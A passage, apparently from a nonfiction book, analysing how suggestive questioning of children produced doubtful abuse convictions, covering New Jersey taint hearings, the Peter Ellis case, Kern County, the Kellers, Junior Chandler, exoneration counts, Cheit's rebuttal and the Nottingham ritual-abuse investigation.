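Normally a judge lets witnesses testify and leaves the jury to decide whether to believe them. But jurors judge witnesses partly by whether they seem sincere. A child who has come to believe a suggestion will seem sincere, because the child is not lying, and cross-examination may reveal nothing. The judges pointed out that the same problem arises with adults. Police can steer a witness towards one face in a line-up, and the witness may later be certain of the choice. New Jersey judges also held hearings before admitting memories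 recovered under hypnosis.

### Who must show what at a taint hearing

1. **The defence asks for a hearing.** It must produce "some evidence" that suggestive or coercive questioning led to the child's statements. This is a low threshold, but a defendant cannot get a hearing just by pointing out that the witness is young.
2. **The prosecution must then show that the evidence is reliable.** It has to do this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not" but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It may argue that the questioning did not affect this particular child, or offer independent support. In an earlier case the same court had listed things that can support a child's statement, such as physical evidence or a matching confession.
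3. **The defence may reply with its own experts.** Experts on both sides can discuss how suggestive the questions were, but they may not say whether they believe the child.
4. **The judge decides separately for each child.** The judge considers whether the statements and future testimony are still reliable enough to outweigh the effects of the bad interviews, and excludes them if they are not.
5. **The jury weighs whatever the judge admits.** Jurors do not learn of the judge's ruling, in case they take it as an endorsement. Experts may again explain the interview methods to them.

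In Michaels's case the judges held that the transcripts already met the first requirement, and they called the prosecution's task in meeting the second "formidable". Prosecutors dropped the case in December 1994, so the hearing never took place. They could have argued that investigators had not influenced the first boy's remark to the nurse, because he made it before any interview, but one ambiguous remark about a thermometer could not have supported more than a hundred charges involving many other children.

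### The objection that the hearing singles out children

John Myers, a law professor whose earlier work on child witnesses the judges had cited, called taint hearings a step in the wrong direction. Critics such as Myers objected that the hearings single out children. American courts had gradually abandoned the assumption that children are unreliable witnesses, and a special test for them might bring it back. Adults also discuss events with the police, relatives and other witnesses before a trial, but usually nobody asks a judge to rule on their memories before they testify.

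The New Jersey judges had tried to meet this objection. They treated a child as no more or less reliable than anyone else until the defence produced evidence of bad questioning, and they could point to similar hearings for adults over line-ups and hypnosis. That answer is good in principle, but the burden is still heavier for children in practice because child abuse cases often have no other evidence. A robbery case may continue without an identification if the police have found the stolen goods, but an abuse case that depends on a four-year-old's account usually ends if the judge excludes it.

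The hearing can also protect an abuser, a drawback that the line-up comparison does not remove. If an interviewer questions an abused child so badly that nobody can rely on the child's true account, a judge who excludes it will protect the abuser because of the interviewer's mistake. Letting the jury hear everything would not solve the problem, since jurors would be no better able to tell that child from one who had absorbed a suggestion.

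Other states have disagreed about the hearing. In 1998 Washington State's Supreme Court declined to require a separate one, and said that defendants could raise the problem when a judge decides whether a child is competent to testify. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court also made taint part of the competency hearing, in *Commonwealth v. Delbridge* (2003), but it put the burden of proof on the defence rather than the prosecution. The defence must produce some evidence of taint and then prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A judge who is left unsure should therefore exclude the child's account in New Jersey but let the jury hear it in Pennsylvania.

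### The Christchurch investigation

In November 1991 a mother in Christchurch, New Zealand, reported a remark her son had made about the genitals of Peter Ellis, who had worked at the Christchurch Civic Childcare Centre since 1986. The boy described no abuse in two interviews. His parents shared their worries with council officials and other parents. The crèche's management committee called a meeting on 2 December, which a detective and a psychologist attended. Parents were told to watch for changes in their children's behaviour, especially several changes together, and to ask only general questions.

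Specialists interviewed children over the next 18 days. None reported abuse at first, and on 20 December the police told the council that there were no allegations. The interviews continued, and a child made the first allegation on 30 January 1992. By the end of the year interviewers had seen 118 children, most of whom disclosed nothing. This counts in the interviewers' favour, since the therapists at McMartin had concluded that almost every child they saw had been abused.

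The police arrested Ellis on 30 March 1992, and he denied everything. 1News' *Peter Ellis case* (2022) notes that the accusations against Ellis, who was gay, came during the moral panic over similar cases in Britain and the United States. As the interviews went on, some children accused his colleagues, his mother and strangers, and described trapdoors and cages hanging from a roof. The police also charged four women who worked at the crèche.

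New Zealand judges could already stop a weak case before trial, and the trial judge did so for three of the four women who had worked with Ellis. Their accuser was a boy who had not mentioned them until his fourth interview, and his mother had questioned him at length. The judge also thought that such bizarre claims needed stronger evidence, but let the charges against Ellis that involved the same boy go to the jury. The case against the fourth woman ended because the child was not available to testify.

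Ellis stood trial alone in April 1993 on 28 charges involving 13 children. The judge dismissed three charges during the trial. The jury convicted Ellis on 16, involving seven children, and acquitted him on the other nine. Ellis was sentenced to ten years in prison and released in February 1999.

### A retraction and two failed appeals

One of the seven, a girl who was nine at the time of the trial, later retracted her evidence. In 1994 the Court of Appeal quashed the three convictions that depended on her and upheld the other 13. A retraction does not prove that the first account was false, because abused children sometimes retract too. But the prosecution had asked the jury to treat the children's accounts as supporting one another because they were similar. Without hers, the others had less support, and the jury might have viewed them differently.

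Ellis's lawyers also argued in 1994 that parents and other children had influenced the complainants. The Court of Appeal replied that the jury had heard that argument and rejected it. A second appeal in 1999 failed for much the same reason. Thomas Eichelbaum, a former chief justice, then concluded after an inquiry that Ellis had not shown the convictions to be unsafe. He accepted that some parents had gone too far in questioning their children, but could not believe that this had produced detailed and similar accounts from so many of them. He also noted that some of the worst questioning came after the child had made the relevant allegation.

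Ellis appealed to the country's highest court in 2019 but died of bladder cancer before it could hear him. According to RNZ's *Supreme Court quashes Peter Ellis' child sex offence convictions* (2022), the judges let his appeal continue, for the first time in New Zealand's legal history. In October 2022 they unanimously quashed his 13 remaining convictions. The Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Peter Hugh McGregor Ellis v R* (2022) gives two main reasons: a psychiatrist had misled the jury about the children's behaviour, and the jury had not understood how great the risk of contamination was.

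### When behaviour is "consistent with" abuse

The court admitted the psychiatrist's evidence under an unusual law. In 1987 New Zealand's Court of Appeal had refused to let a psychologist compare a girl's behaviour with that of abused children. One judge said such evidence might be acceptable if research could identify signs that were "clear and unmistakable". Two years later Parliament set a much lower threshold in section 23G of the Evidence Act, which let a child psychiatrist or psychologist say whether a child's behaviour was "consistent or inconsistent with" that of sexually abused children of the same age. The expert could not say whether the child was truthful or had been abused.

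Karen Zelas, the prosecution's psychiatrist, had supervised the interviewers and advised the police before she testified. She gave evidence for nearly two days and described 20 kinds of behaviour as consistent with abuse. They included bad dreams, tantrums, bed-wetting and other toileting problems, stomach aches, fear of animals and poor coordination, as well as sexual behaviour. When a lawyer asked what she meant by "consistent", she said the behaviour "occurs in a significant proportion of sexually abused children".

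That definition leaves out children who have not been abused. If 60% of abused four-year-olds have nightmares, nightmares are "consistent with" abuse whether 10% or 60% of other four-year-olds have them, but they are evidence of abuse only in the first case. In 2005 the Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in another case, saying that behaviour equally common among abused and non-abused children would be unlikely to prove anything.

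A denial is also "consistent with" abuse by Zelas's definition, since a significant proportion of abused children do not disclose when interviewed. An expert can therefore truthfully say that one child's disclosure and another child's denial are both consistent with abuse. The accommodation syndrome made this easier by giving the expert a reason for the denial. If jurors take "consistent with" to mean "points to", both answers seem to count against the defendant.

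After the cross-examination, the prosecution's lawyer asked the psychiatrist, Zelas, whether any range of behaviour was inconsistent with abuse. She said it wasn't really possible to name another group of symptoms that would be, except behaviour caused entirely by something like an intellectual disability. Under her test, a child's behaviour could therefore support an allegation but almost never count against it.

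Zelas's evidence about two of the children shows how a change for better or worse after an allegation could seem to confirm it. One girl had poor physical skills, which her mother said improved after the girl began to talk about abuse. Zelas linked the improvement to the disclosure and said the emotional effects of "having been abused" seemed to have held the girl back. A boy had developed fears at night since his disclosure, and Zelas considered that consistent with abuse too.

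The boy's parents had recently separated, which might also have explained his fears. Zelas accepted this, but said one would need to look for other causes "if there were not detailed information coming from a child which suggested sexual abuse". The Supreme Court of New Zealand called this kind of argument "dangerous circular reasoning". The allegation was the reason for attributing the boy's fears to abuse, and the fears were then treated as evidence for the allegation.

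Suppose, for example, that the chance of abuse is initially 50%, that abused children are five times as likely as others to make a certain allegation, and that night fears are equally common in both groups. The allegation raises the chance to 83%, and the fears should not change it. An expert who treats the fears as a sign of abuse because of the allegation has in effect counted the allegation twice. If it counts at full strength both times, the chance rises to 96% without any new evidence of abuse.

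Zelas also told the jury that a cluster of symptoms was more likely to indicate abuse than a single symptom. But most of these symptoms are also signs of anxiety, so anxiety alone could give a child many of them. The mother of the boy whose parents had separated asked him at least once a week whether Ellis had touched his genitals or bottom. Those questions alone might disturb a small child's sleep and make him afraid of the crèche. Experts on both sides of the final appeal agreed that by 1993 there was no scientific consensus that any cluster was diagnostic. The psychologist Frederick Seymour, one of the prosecution's experts, knew of no study showing that abuse was more likely when a child had more symptoms.

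Sexual behaviour is a better sign of abuse than bed-wetting. All the experts agreed that inappropriate sexual knowledge or behaviour in a young child can justify further enquiries. But a conviction needs stronger evidence, and an allegation that emerges from the investigation does not make the original behaviour proof of abuse.

The prosecution made the problem worse with a chart that listed the children along one side and the 20 behaviours along the other. A detective or a colleague marked an X whenever a child or parent mentioned that behaviour in evidence. The marks covered about five years and did not show how long a problem had lasted or what else was happening in the family. Most preschool children will sleep badly or have tantrums at some point in five years. The jurors had the chart while they deliberated, but no transcript of the cross-examination.

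The Court of Appeal had decided in 1994 that the jury saw the chart in proper perspective, because it acquitted Ellis of the charges involving four of the children listed. The Supreme Court thought the acquittals proved little, since the jury might have had many reasons for them.

The defence's psychiatrist, Keith Le Page, rightly said that most of the behaviours were general signs of stress and that an expert needed to know the family's history. But he took "consistent with" to mean "proves", and so told the jury that behaviour which did not prove abuse was *inconsistent* with it. The trial judge told the jurors that Le Page had misunderstood the law. Neither expert had given them the estimate they needed of how common each behaviour is in children who have not been abused.

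### What the jury did not learn about contamination

The jury heard that parents had asked leading questions, because the defence made this the centre of its case, but it lacked an accurate account of how much this mattered. Zelas told jurors that children were as good as adults at distinguishing things they had done from things they had only imagined or heard suggested. She also said that a child repeating an adult's suggestion could not give convincing detail and would probably sound more like an adult. Jurors who accepted this would have believed they could detect contamination by watching the tapes. In the experiments on false accounts, professionals who tried this did no better than chance.

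Zelas had been more worried in private. In August 1992 she wrote to the police that one girl's parents had drawn out her allegations "by highly leading questioning", and that a boy's brother and parents had done the same. The boy's parents had also interrogated him about "ritual" abuse between interviews on three consecutive days, and each time he told the interviewer what they had got him to say the night before. Ellis's lawyer did not know about the letter at the trial, and Zelas did not mention these concerns in her evidence.

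Harlene Hayne, a memory researcher who gave evidence for Ellis's side when the Supreme Court heard the appeal in October 2021, identified 14 possible sources of contamination. Parents had met regularly, and one mother had compiled a list of the children's allegations for others to take home. Some complainants played together. One girl had made a booklet about the allegations with her mother before her interview. The seven complainants were first interviewed an average of 592 days after leaving the crèche, and a delay that long makes young children more suggestible.

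The most telling evidence came from Gail Goodman, a prosecution expert whose early studies Lyon had used to argue that children can resist suggestion. She disagreed with Hayne about how easily memories change, but agreed that contamination had probably had a "profound and pervasive adverse effect" in this case. She rated the risk of contamination as high for four of the six children whose accounts still supported convictions.

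Two other prosecution experts, Seymour and Suzanne Blackwell, replied that an opportunity for contamination is not proof that it happened. Seymour accepted that four of the children had told interviewers things connected with their parents' suggestive questions, but said this would be contamination only if the resulting memory was false, since a leading question can also prompt a true answer. This is a fair point, and nobody could say which of the children's statements were true. But the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and an answer a child might give whether or not the abuse happened is weak evidence that it did.

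The prosecution also objected to judging a 1993 trial by later science. The Supreme Court of New Zealand replied that it could not ignore evidence that an expert had misinformed the jury. It also found that some of what Zelas said was wrong even by the standards of the time. Researchers had already published work showing that young children are worse than adults at identifying the source of a memory.

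The judges thought some interviews were too long and some questions were leading, but they did not decide whether the interviews had been good enough. Several experts agreed that even an excellent interview could not restore a memory that parents had already altered. A judge holding a hearing like the one in New Jersey, which focuses on investigators' questions, might therefore have missed much of the problem in Christchurch without also looking closely at what happened at home.

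Newer medical knowledge also weakened the case. A doctor had told the jury that a notch in one girl's hymen was very probably caused by an injury. Dawn Elder, a paediatrician, told the Supreme Court that doctors now consider such notches a normal variation, and the prosecution did not challenge her.

The judges rejected other arguments from Ellis's lawyer, who complained that prosecutors had chosen charges that avoided the strangest allegations and had not played all the interviews. They answered that the defence could have asked for more tapes, and that the jury had heard plenty of strange claims anyway, including one that Ellis and three colleagues had put children in an oven.

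Some children's accounts were less doubtful than others. Goodman rated the risk of contamination as relatively low for one girl, who had been interviewed only once and did not play with the other complainants. Before the investigation began, a boy had told his mother that Ellis had urinated and defecated on children, but then said he was joking. Goodman thought this might have been an early disclosure, a rumour or the truth. The judges quashed the convictions involving these two children too, because the prosecution had used the children's accounts to support one another, so doubt about some of them affected the whole case.

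1News reported that the court had exonerated Ellis. The judges found a miscarriage of justice, meaning that the errors might have affected the verdicts, but made no finding that he was innocent. Tahana (2022), in *Supreme Court quashes Peter Ellis' child abuse convictions*, reported that parents of children from the crèche were shocked and saddened. If Ellis had lived, the judges would have had to consider a second trial, though the children would have been describing events from more than 30 years before.

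## Kern County and Oak Hill, and how convictions were undone

Peter Ellis's convictions stood for 29 years, and American courts took almost as long to overturn some convictions from the same period. The defendants were often still in prison when the courts ruled. The largest group of these convictions came from Kern County, California, where the allegations began in 1982, a year before the first complaint at the McMartin Preschool.

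### How the Kern County rings grew

That year two sisters accused their parents, Alvin and Debbie McCuan, of sexual abuse. The girls' step-grandmother, who had custody of them, appears to have coached them. They described a "sex ring" that also included Scott and Brenda Kniffen, and the Kniffens' two sons then said they were victims too. In 1984 the four parents received prison sentences totalling more than 1,000 years.

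Six similar cases followed in the county, and as many as 60 children testified to abuse. Several local social workers had attended a seminar that presented satanic ritual abuse as a major part of child sexual abuse, and had used *Michelle Remembers* as training material.

Each accusation gave investigators new suspects, many of whom had children who could be questioned next. If those children also reported abuse, they seemed to confirm what the first children had said. But their reports were independent evidence only if the interviewers had not told them about the earlier claims.

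An interviewer can build a ring in this way even if children give few false answers. Suppose an interviewer asks a girl about ten adults, none of whom has abused her. If she wrongly says yes 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that she will accuse at least one of them. At 17%, the error rate for suggestive questions alone in the first McMartin experiment, the chance is 84%. Both figures assume that her answers are independent, which real answers are not. One false yes can bring another family under investigation, and the interviewer can then ask that family's children about the same ten adults.

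Some of the stories should have been easy to confirm. According to the National Registry of Exonerations' *Exonerations in the U.S., 1989-2012* (2012), children described as many as 14 adults hanging them from hooks, giving them injections that left large bruises and making them inhale 18-inch lines of cocaine or heroin. That much heroin would probably have put a small child in hospital, but nobody found any physical evidence for these claims.

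In 1986 the California attorney general's office criticised the county's investigators for questioning children repeatedly and suggestively, and for doing too little to corroborate what they said. The Kniffens and McCuans nevertheless remained in prison until a court overturned their convictions in 1996.

Kern County convicted at least 36 people in these cases. Appeal courts later overturned 34 of the convictions, and two prisoners died before they could clear their names. Ed Jagels became district attorney in 1983 and kept the job for more than 25 years, so most of the prisoners were seeking release from the same district attorney whose office had convicted them.

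### What the children said as adults

John Stoll, a 41-year-old carpenter, was sentenced to 40 years on 17 counts, the longest sentence among four defendants in a case that relied on the testimony of young boys. He was one of the last Kern County prisoners to go free. In 2004 four of the boys, by then in their late twenties, testified that he had never molested them. Forejustice's *Wrongly Convicted Database Record* adds that they described investigators "dogging" them for hours until they gave false evidence, and that a fifth witness had no memory of any abuse by Stoll. A judge overturned the conviction that April, after Stoll had spent almost 20 years in prison.

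The four men said they had always known that Stoll had not touched them. Retractions can be false, but Stoll was not their father, and as adults they did not risk losing a home by telling the truth. Money is a possible motive, since the county later settled claims by alleged victims as well as by former prisoners. Stoll's son, who had also accused him, did not retract.

Other children came to believe what they had said. In 1991 a court in San Antonio, Texas, convicted Melvin Quinney of indecency with a child and sentenced him to 20 years. In KSAT's *End of a very long nightmare* (2023), his son recalled telling people in therapy sessions that nothing had happened, "and that wasn't a good enough answer for them". He said that at some point "I just started buying into it." He retracted his accusation in court in 2022, more than 20 years after his father had left prison.

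People can retract a false accusation only if they know, or come to realise, that it was false. Stoll's accusers had known all along, and Quinney's son realised it later. A witness whose memory has permanently changed may never retract, even if the defendant is innocent. Courts that wait for retractions will therefore tend to help defendants whose accusers knowingly lied, and to leave in prison some of those whose accusers' memories were most thoroughly changed by questioning.

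### The Kellers and the emergency-room doctor

Fran and Dan Keller ran a small day-care centre in Oak Hill, a district of Austin, Texas. In the summer of 1991 a therapist was treating one of the children, a three-year-old girl, for behavioural problems connected with her parents' divorce. IBTimes UK's *Couple awarded $3.4m after being wrongly jailed for 21 years* reports that the girl first described a spanking, and that her account grew to include rape and orgies after intense questioning by her mother and the therapist.

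Her mother went to the police, who told the lawyer who later prosecuted the case. The prosecutor contacted a friend whose child went to the same centre and saw the same therapist. Two more children eventually made similar accusations. Parents, therapists and police questioned the children repeatedly, using information from Believe the Children, an organisation founded by McMartin parents.

The children said that the Kellers had served them drinks containing blood and killed a baby. They said the Kellers had also flown them to Mexico, where soldiers abused them, and brought them back in time for their parents to collect them. According to The Intercept's *Convicted of a crime that never happened* (2016), they also said that Fran Keller had cut a finger off a gorilla in a local park. Investigators can check claims about a flight or an injured gorilla, but nobody corroborated any of these allegations.

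Suspicion spread to public officials. Police questioned one officer's former husband for several hours and gave him two lie detector tests, until he confessed to abusing a child, though not to any ritual. He withdrew the confession the next morning, and even the investigating officer did not believe it.

The trial lasted six days. The girl whose statements had started the case told the court that no abuse had taken place and that someone had coached her to say it had. A satanic abuse expert with doubtful qualifications testified for the prosecution. In 1992 the Kellers each received a 48-year sentence.

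The prosecution's only physical evidence came from Michael Mouw, an emergency-room doctor who had examined the girl on the night she first accused Dan Keller. He told the jury that he had seen two tears in her hymen that were less than 24 hours old and consistent with sexual abuse. Jurors who believed him had a reason to discount the girl's denial in court, because the prosecution's account explained a recent injury.

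About three years after the trial, Mouw went to a medical seminar where the speaker showed slides of normal anatomy in young girls. One photograph was identical to what he had seen in the child. In 2013 he told a court, "I was mistaken." He had seen a real but normal feature and taken it for an injury because he did not know how much healthy children vary.

His correction removed the only evidence that did not come from a child or from a confession that the police distrusted. It does not prove that nobody abused the girl, because most abused children have normal examinations. Fran Keller left prison in November 2013 and her husband soon afterwards. The district attorney's office accepted that there was a reasonable likelihood that the medical testimony had affected the verdict.

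The Kellers won the reversal of their convictions in 2015, but ABA Journal's *Day care providers who blame satanic panic for 21-year prison stint* notes that this fell short of full exoneration. The reversal meant that the trial had gone wrong, and prosecutors could in principle have tried them again. In June 2017 the district attorney, Margaret Moore, dropped the charges because she believed that the Kellers were actually innocent. Texas awarded them $3.4 million two months later.

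### The interview transcripts in the Chandler case

In other cases, lawyers discovered that prosecutors had withheld records. Junior Chandler drove a day-care van in Madison County, North Carolina. The Assembly, a news magazine in the state, traces the case to a mother's complaint in April 1986 that her four-year-old son had got hold of marijuana. She implied that Chandler had supplied it. The boy told a social worker that he had seen only his parents use it.

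A month later another mother reported sexual remarks by her daughter, though she also told a medical examiner that the girl denied anyone had touched her. The two families took out private arrest warrants. The boy's parents then went to the local newspaper, and some other parents read about the allegations there before making their own. By the end of May Chandler faced 21 charges. The first jury could not agree on a verdict, and a second convicted him in 1987. He received two life sentences plus 21 years.

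A paediatrician told the jury that she had found definitive signs of abuse in all five girls she examined. Doctors then commonly believed that a vaginal opening wider than 4 mm indicated abuse, but they no longer think so. She and two other witnesses described what the children had said, relying on a social worker's summaries. Chandler's lawyers did not receive the full transcripts until 2015, and say that every child in them at first denied being abused.

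Judge Gary Gavenus held a hearing in August 2023. The Assembly reports that he found the summaries contained "outright fabrications", left out denials, and presented some answers to interviewers' questions as unprompted statements. But Gavenus upheld the convictions because he thought the prosecution still had enough evidence. At the later appeal hearing, the state's lawyer denied any fabrication. Chandler was 68 and still in prison, with the appeal undecided.

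None of the children, now adults, has retracted their accusations. James Coleman, one of Chandler's lawyers, thinks they grew up believing Chandler had abused them because adults told them so. At the hearing, one of the appeal judges, Donna Stroud, compared this to her third birthday, which she thinks she remembers because people have often told her about it.

Coleman also said that a state investigator had concluded that relatives had probably abused at least two of the children. The defence did not receive an investigative report about one of these relatives, the father of an alleged victim, until 2016. If the investigator was right, the case against Chandler may have left real abusers at home with their children.

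### Why the courts took so long

Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the child witnesses had to grow up and doctors had to learn what normal anatomy looks like in children. But Mouw saw the slides in about 1995 and did not correct his evidence under oath until 2013. There is no routine procedure for telling courts that medical opinion they relied on has changed.

These prisoners also faced a more basic difficulty, because they were trying to prove that a crime had never happened. The National Registry of Exonerations explains that innocent people most often clear themselves by showing that someone else committed the crime, for example through DNA. That is impossible if there was no crime. In many child abuse cases the assault was said to have happened months or years before anyone reported it, so there was never any physical evidence to retest. The prisoner's only hope is that the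 accuser will retract, and even then the courts may not act. A Michigan man's daughter withdrew her accusation in 1997, but he was not exonerated until 2005.

Plea bargains closed other cases for good. Police in Wenatchee, Washington, arrested 43 people in 1994 and 1995 and alleged that they had abused 60 children a total of 29,726 times. Many of the accused were poor or had intellectual disabilities. Thirty pleaded guilty or lost at trial. In 1996 a girl who had been a key witness said on video that she had made her accusations under pressure. In 1998 a judge wrote that the lead detective could get young witnesses "to say whatever he wanted them to say".

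All 30 were free by the end of 2000, but only 11 had been exonerated. Seven others won their appeals and then pleaded no contest to lesser charges in exchange for no more prison time. After years in prison, a person has a strong reason to accept such a deal, whether guilty or innocent. The remaining 12 had taken pleas early on and had already served short or suspended sentences.

### How many people have been cleared

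The National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of people cleared after conviction, has a category called "child sex abuse hysteria". Its *Interpreting Registry Data* defines the category as people convicted in the wave of prosecutions in the 1980s and 1990s that relied on aggressive and suggestive interviews with children. The cases generally included bizarre claims, often about satanic rituals, but a case does not need a satanic claim to qualify.

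To count as exonerated, a person must be free of every consequence of the conviction. They must also have been declared innocent by an official, or have received a full pardon, an acquittal or a dismissal of all charges after new evidence of innocence emerged. That evidence need not be the official reason for the decision.

In 2012 the registry counted 48 exonerations in this category.

| Place | People convicted | Exonerated by 2012 |
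|---|---|---|
| Kern County | At least 36 | 20 |
| Wenatchee | 30 | 11 |
| Elsewhere in the United States | Not known | 17 |
| Registry's national totals | More than 70 | 48 |

The figure of "more than 70" convictions, which journalists often repeat, must be too low. Kern County and Wenatchee account for at least 66, and the 17 people exonerated elsewhere bring the total to at least 83, without counting anyone elsewhere whose conviction still stands. Kern County had 34 overturned convictions but only 20 exonerations, probably because the registry applies a stricter test. An appeal court can overturn a conviction because the trial was unfair, without any new evidence of innocence.

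Later cases, including those of the Kellers and four women from San Antonio, took the total past 50. *Texas continues to exonerate people who were wrongly convicted during 'satanic panic'* (Flahive, 2023) lists them among the people the state has cleared. In February 2022 Nancy Smith, a bus driver from Lorain, Ohio, cleared her name 27 years after her conviction.

Quinney's exoneration in 2023 is among the most recent. He had served eight years and then had to register as a sex offender, and his four children had gone into foster care. According to the Innocence Project of Texas' *Melvin Quinney*, he got back in touch with his children after posting a photograph on Facebook in 2012, and in 2020 they asked the group to help clear him. The district attorney's office supported the application, but the state's highest criminal court did not rule until February 2023. That April, onlookers applauded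 as the court that had convicted him formally discharged him (Texas Public Radio, 2023).

### Cheit's defence of the prosecutions

Cheit (2014), a political scientist at Brown University, argued in *The Witch-Hunt Narrative* against the usual account of these cases, in which suggestive interviewers, overzealous prosecutors and a gullible press produced dozens of baseless prosecutions. He spent 15 years researching the original court records and concluded that the evidence for this account was weak and that those who told it had often ignored significant evidence of abuse. He denied that there had been "an epidemic of 'witch hunts'" in the 1980s and thought the account had made people too ready to dismiss what children said.

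Cheit made a useful contribution by going back to the records, because much writing about the cases relied on other people's summaries. But his conclusion combines several claims that need different amounts of evidence. A child's remark may justify an investigation without justifying a charge, and evidence that someone abused a child may not show that the defendant did. Chandler could have been wrongly convicted even if his case began with real abuse.

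Cheit argued that critics had obscured medical evidence of penetrating injuries in the McMartin case. This argument is weak if it depends on tiny scars, because doctors later found such scars in children who had not been abused too. A favourable review of his book *The Witch-Hunt Narrative*, published under the same title in a journal of psychiatry and law, adds that parents and neighbours had complained of Ray Buckey exposing himself and offering children pornography.

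A complaint made before September 1983 could be more important because it would be independent of the police letter to parents, while a later one might have resulted from it. Either way, the complaints concerned only one of the seven people prosecutors charged, and no jury convicted him.

Critics also questioned whether Cheit had described the records fairly. Friends of Justice (2014), a personal blog, quotes the journalist Cathy Young, who noted that McMartin and the Kelly Michaels case take up more than a third of the book. Much of Cheit's account of them relies on transcripts, investigators' records and his own interviews, which readers cannot easily check. Young examined the account closely and found "verifiable inaccuracies" and slanted interpretations. James Wood, one of the psychologists behind the McMartin experiments, and three co-authors also challenged the book's accuracy in a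 2017 journal article. One co-author was the journalist Debbie Nathan. Cheit had attacked her account of the cases, so neither side was neutral.

The sharpest disagreement was over Nancy Smith, who drove children to Head Start, a federal preschool programme. Prosecutors said that she and Joseph Allen, a man with a criminal record, had taken children from the programme and abused them. Cheit defended the convictions. The National Center for Reason and Justice, which campaigns for people it considers wrongly accused, wrote a rebuttal. An extract in Reason's *When Satan Was Spotted at Head Start* accuses him of using masses of minor detail to make the case look proved.

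Smith won her exoneration eight years after the book came out, with the county prosecutor's support, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Innocence Project helps Lorain, Ohio, woman clear her name* (2022). The prosecutor's support damages Cheit's argument, since prosecutors rarely help to undo their own office's convictions. But the exoneration was a legal decision and does not resolve each of his points about the evidence.

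Some critics overreach too. Mark Godsey, director of the Ohio project, said that the charges in the day-care cases were often made for financial gain from lawsuits against the centres. That may explain a few of the charges, but the McMartin parents who dug for buried animals probably believed their children.

A prosecutor opposing Chandler's appeal cited Cheit's book and complained that convicted child molesters were seeking "innocence by association" with defendants in other cases. He was right that Chandler's case should be judged on its own facts, but by the same reasoning, evidence of guilt in the cases Cheit studied is not evidence against Chandler.

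The dispute matters to abused children as well as to prisoners. Little Rascals Day Care Case (2014), a campaign website, quotes a New York Times article by Emily Bazelon, who agreed that a habit of disbelieving children would be a damning legacy. But psychologists on both sides of Cheit's argument described the science to her differently than he did.

### Why nobody can count the false accusations

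Cheit's argument would be easier to settle if anyone knew what share of the accusations were false. The registry's 48 exonerations and 70 convictions do not show that at least two-thirds of the convictions were wrong. The figure of 70 is doubtful, and the cases were selected because they looked like errors, so they cannot be used to estimate the error rate in all child abuse cases. The registry's category includes only people who have been exonerated, and the wider total covers only prosecutions that its researchers had already classed as hysteria.

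The number of exonerations also depends on how hard people look for mistakes. There could be 48 exonerations because courts wrongly convicted 60 people and lawyers uncovered 80% of the mistakes, or because courts wrongly convicted 480 and lawyers uncovered only 10%. About two-thirds of the 48 came from Kern County and Wenatchee, where one discredited investigation threw doubt on many convictions at once. A man whose only accuser is his stepdaughter can't rely on related cases to throw doubt on his conviction.

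In 2012 the registry listed 23 single-defendant cases in which someone had made up the abuse, often during a divorce or custody dispute. It said it had "no idea" how often such convictions occur. Known exonerations for child sexual abuse of every kind have since risen from 102 to 339, according to a count researchers published in 2026. Most exonerations come years after the conviction, and the registry also adds old cases as it finds them, so the increase does not mean that false convictions have become three times as common.

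Acquittals are no better as a measure. A jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, so some people it acquits will be guilty. Most jurors in the first McMartin trial thought somebody had abused the children but did not know who. Many accusations also never reach a jury. In Cleveland, the authorities removed dozens of children from their homes but prosecuted very few parents, so a count of verdicts would leave out most of the families.

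To measure the rate of false accusations, researchers would need a representative sample of accusations and evidence other than the child's statement, such as a recording or an infection, to establish whether each one was true. Few cases have such evidence, and those that do are not typical.

The defendants in a discredited case may include someone who does abuse children. One of Stoll's co-defendants, who had briefly rented his pool house, already had two convictions for child molestation. When Stoll went free, this man went to a mental hospital for sexual offenders because of those convictions. He left in 2009, and in 2013 he pleaded guilty to sexually abusing three young boys.

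## Ritual abuse allegations in Nottingham, Rochdale and Orkney

In Nottingham, unlike in many of the American cases, there was no doubt that children had been abused. In February 1989 ten adults from one extended family faced 53 charges of incest, indecent assault and cruelty against 21 of the family's children, and the court imposed long prison sentences. (IICSA's *Child protection issues in the early 1990s* gives the number of children as 23.) Before the trial, some of the children had also begun to describe witches, murdered babies and secret tunnels. Their social workers concluded that the family belonged to a satanic cult, an idea that had reached Britain from America, and passed it on to colleagues elsewhere. Within two years, social workers in Rochdale and Orkney had removed more children because of similar fears, although the Cleveland inquiry had recently told professionals to keep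 an open mind and limit the number of interviews.

### The foster parents' diaries in Nottingham

Social services removed seven of the children in October 1987, three months after the row over Cleveland broke out. The children were already wards of court, so social workers and police needed a judge's permission to interview them. Instead, social services asked the foster parents to keep diaries of anything important the children said or did. This left the questioning to foster parents, who had no rules on interviewing to follow.

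The diaries described extensive sexual abuse and helped to persuade the High Court to place the children in council care. They also described "witch parties" at which adults killed sheep and babies. The police investigated these claims without involving social workers and found nothing to support them. The police worried that defence lawyers would use the diaries to discredit the children at the trial, and by June 1988 they refused to accept any more diaries. The social workers thought the police were trying to close the subject.

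In July 1989 the chief constable and the director of social services referred the dispute to a joint team of two detectives and two social workers who had not worked on the case. The team's report was more than 600 pages long. Three journalists, Anning, Hebditch and Jervis, later put a shorter version from June 1990 online with an introduction titled *Why we decided to publish the JET Report*.

The team began by assuming the satanic abuse was real until proven otherwise. It had police search for tunnels under Wollaton Hall, a mansion in Nottingham, and asked a Home Office pathologist to examine bones from a storeroom there. Children and adults in the family had described tunnels, underground rooms or swimming pools at six places. The team found no tunnels or secret rooms, and the only swimming pool it found was newer than the stories about it.

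Three adults in the family had seemed to confirm the children's accounts, but one of them told police in August 1988 that she had invented hers. She said her social worker had interviewed her about 20 times and she got tired of saying no. The team also found that the council had left copies of the diaries in the family's homes, and that the social worker had shown them to her. The adults' stories therefore did not independently support the children's.

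### How the witch stories spread

Social workers said the number of children telling the same story had convinced them, but the important diaries concerned only four children in three foster homes. The children visited one another, and the foster parents met every fortnight. Until February 1988 all four children talked almost entirely about their own family and what had happened at home.

On 9 February a consultant hired by social services gave the foster parents a list of satanic "indicators", which included animal sacrifice, drinking blood, killing children and journeys to other places. An American social worker whom the FBI did not take very seriously had written the list. The consultant had got it from a television researcher, who later told the team that in three years he had found no tangible evidence of satanic abuse. After the briefing, the foster parents asked leading questions such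 as "Have you ever been to a farm?" They also drove the children around to look for places where the parties might have happened.

The diaries show three of the themes appearing in each foster home in early 1988.

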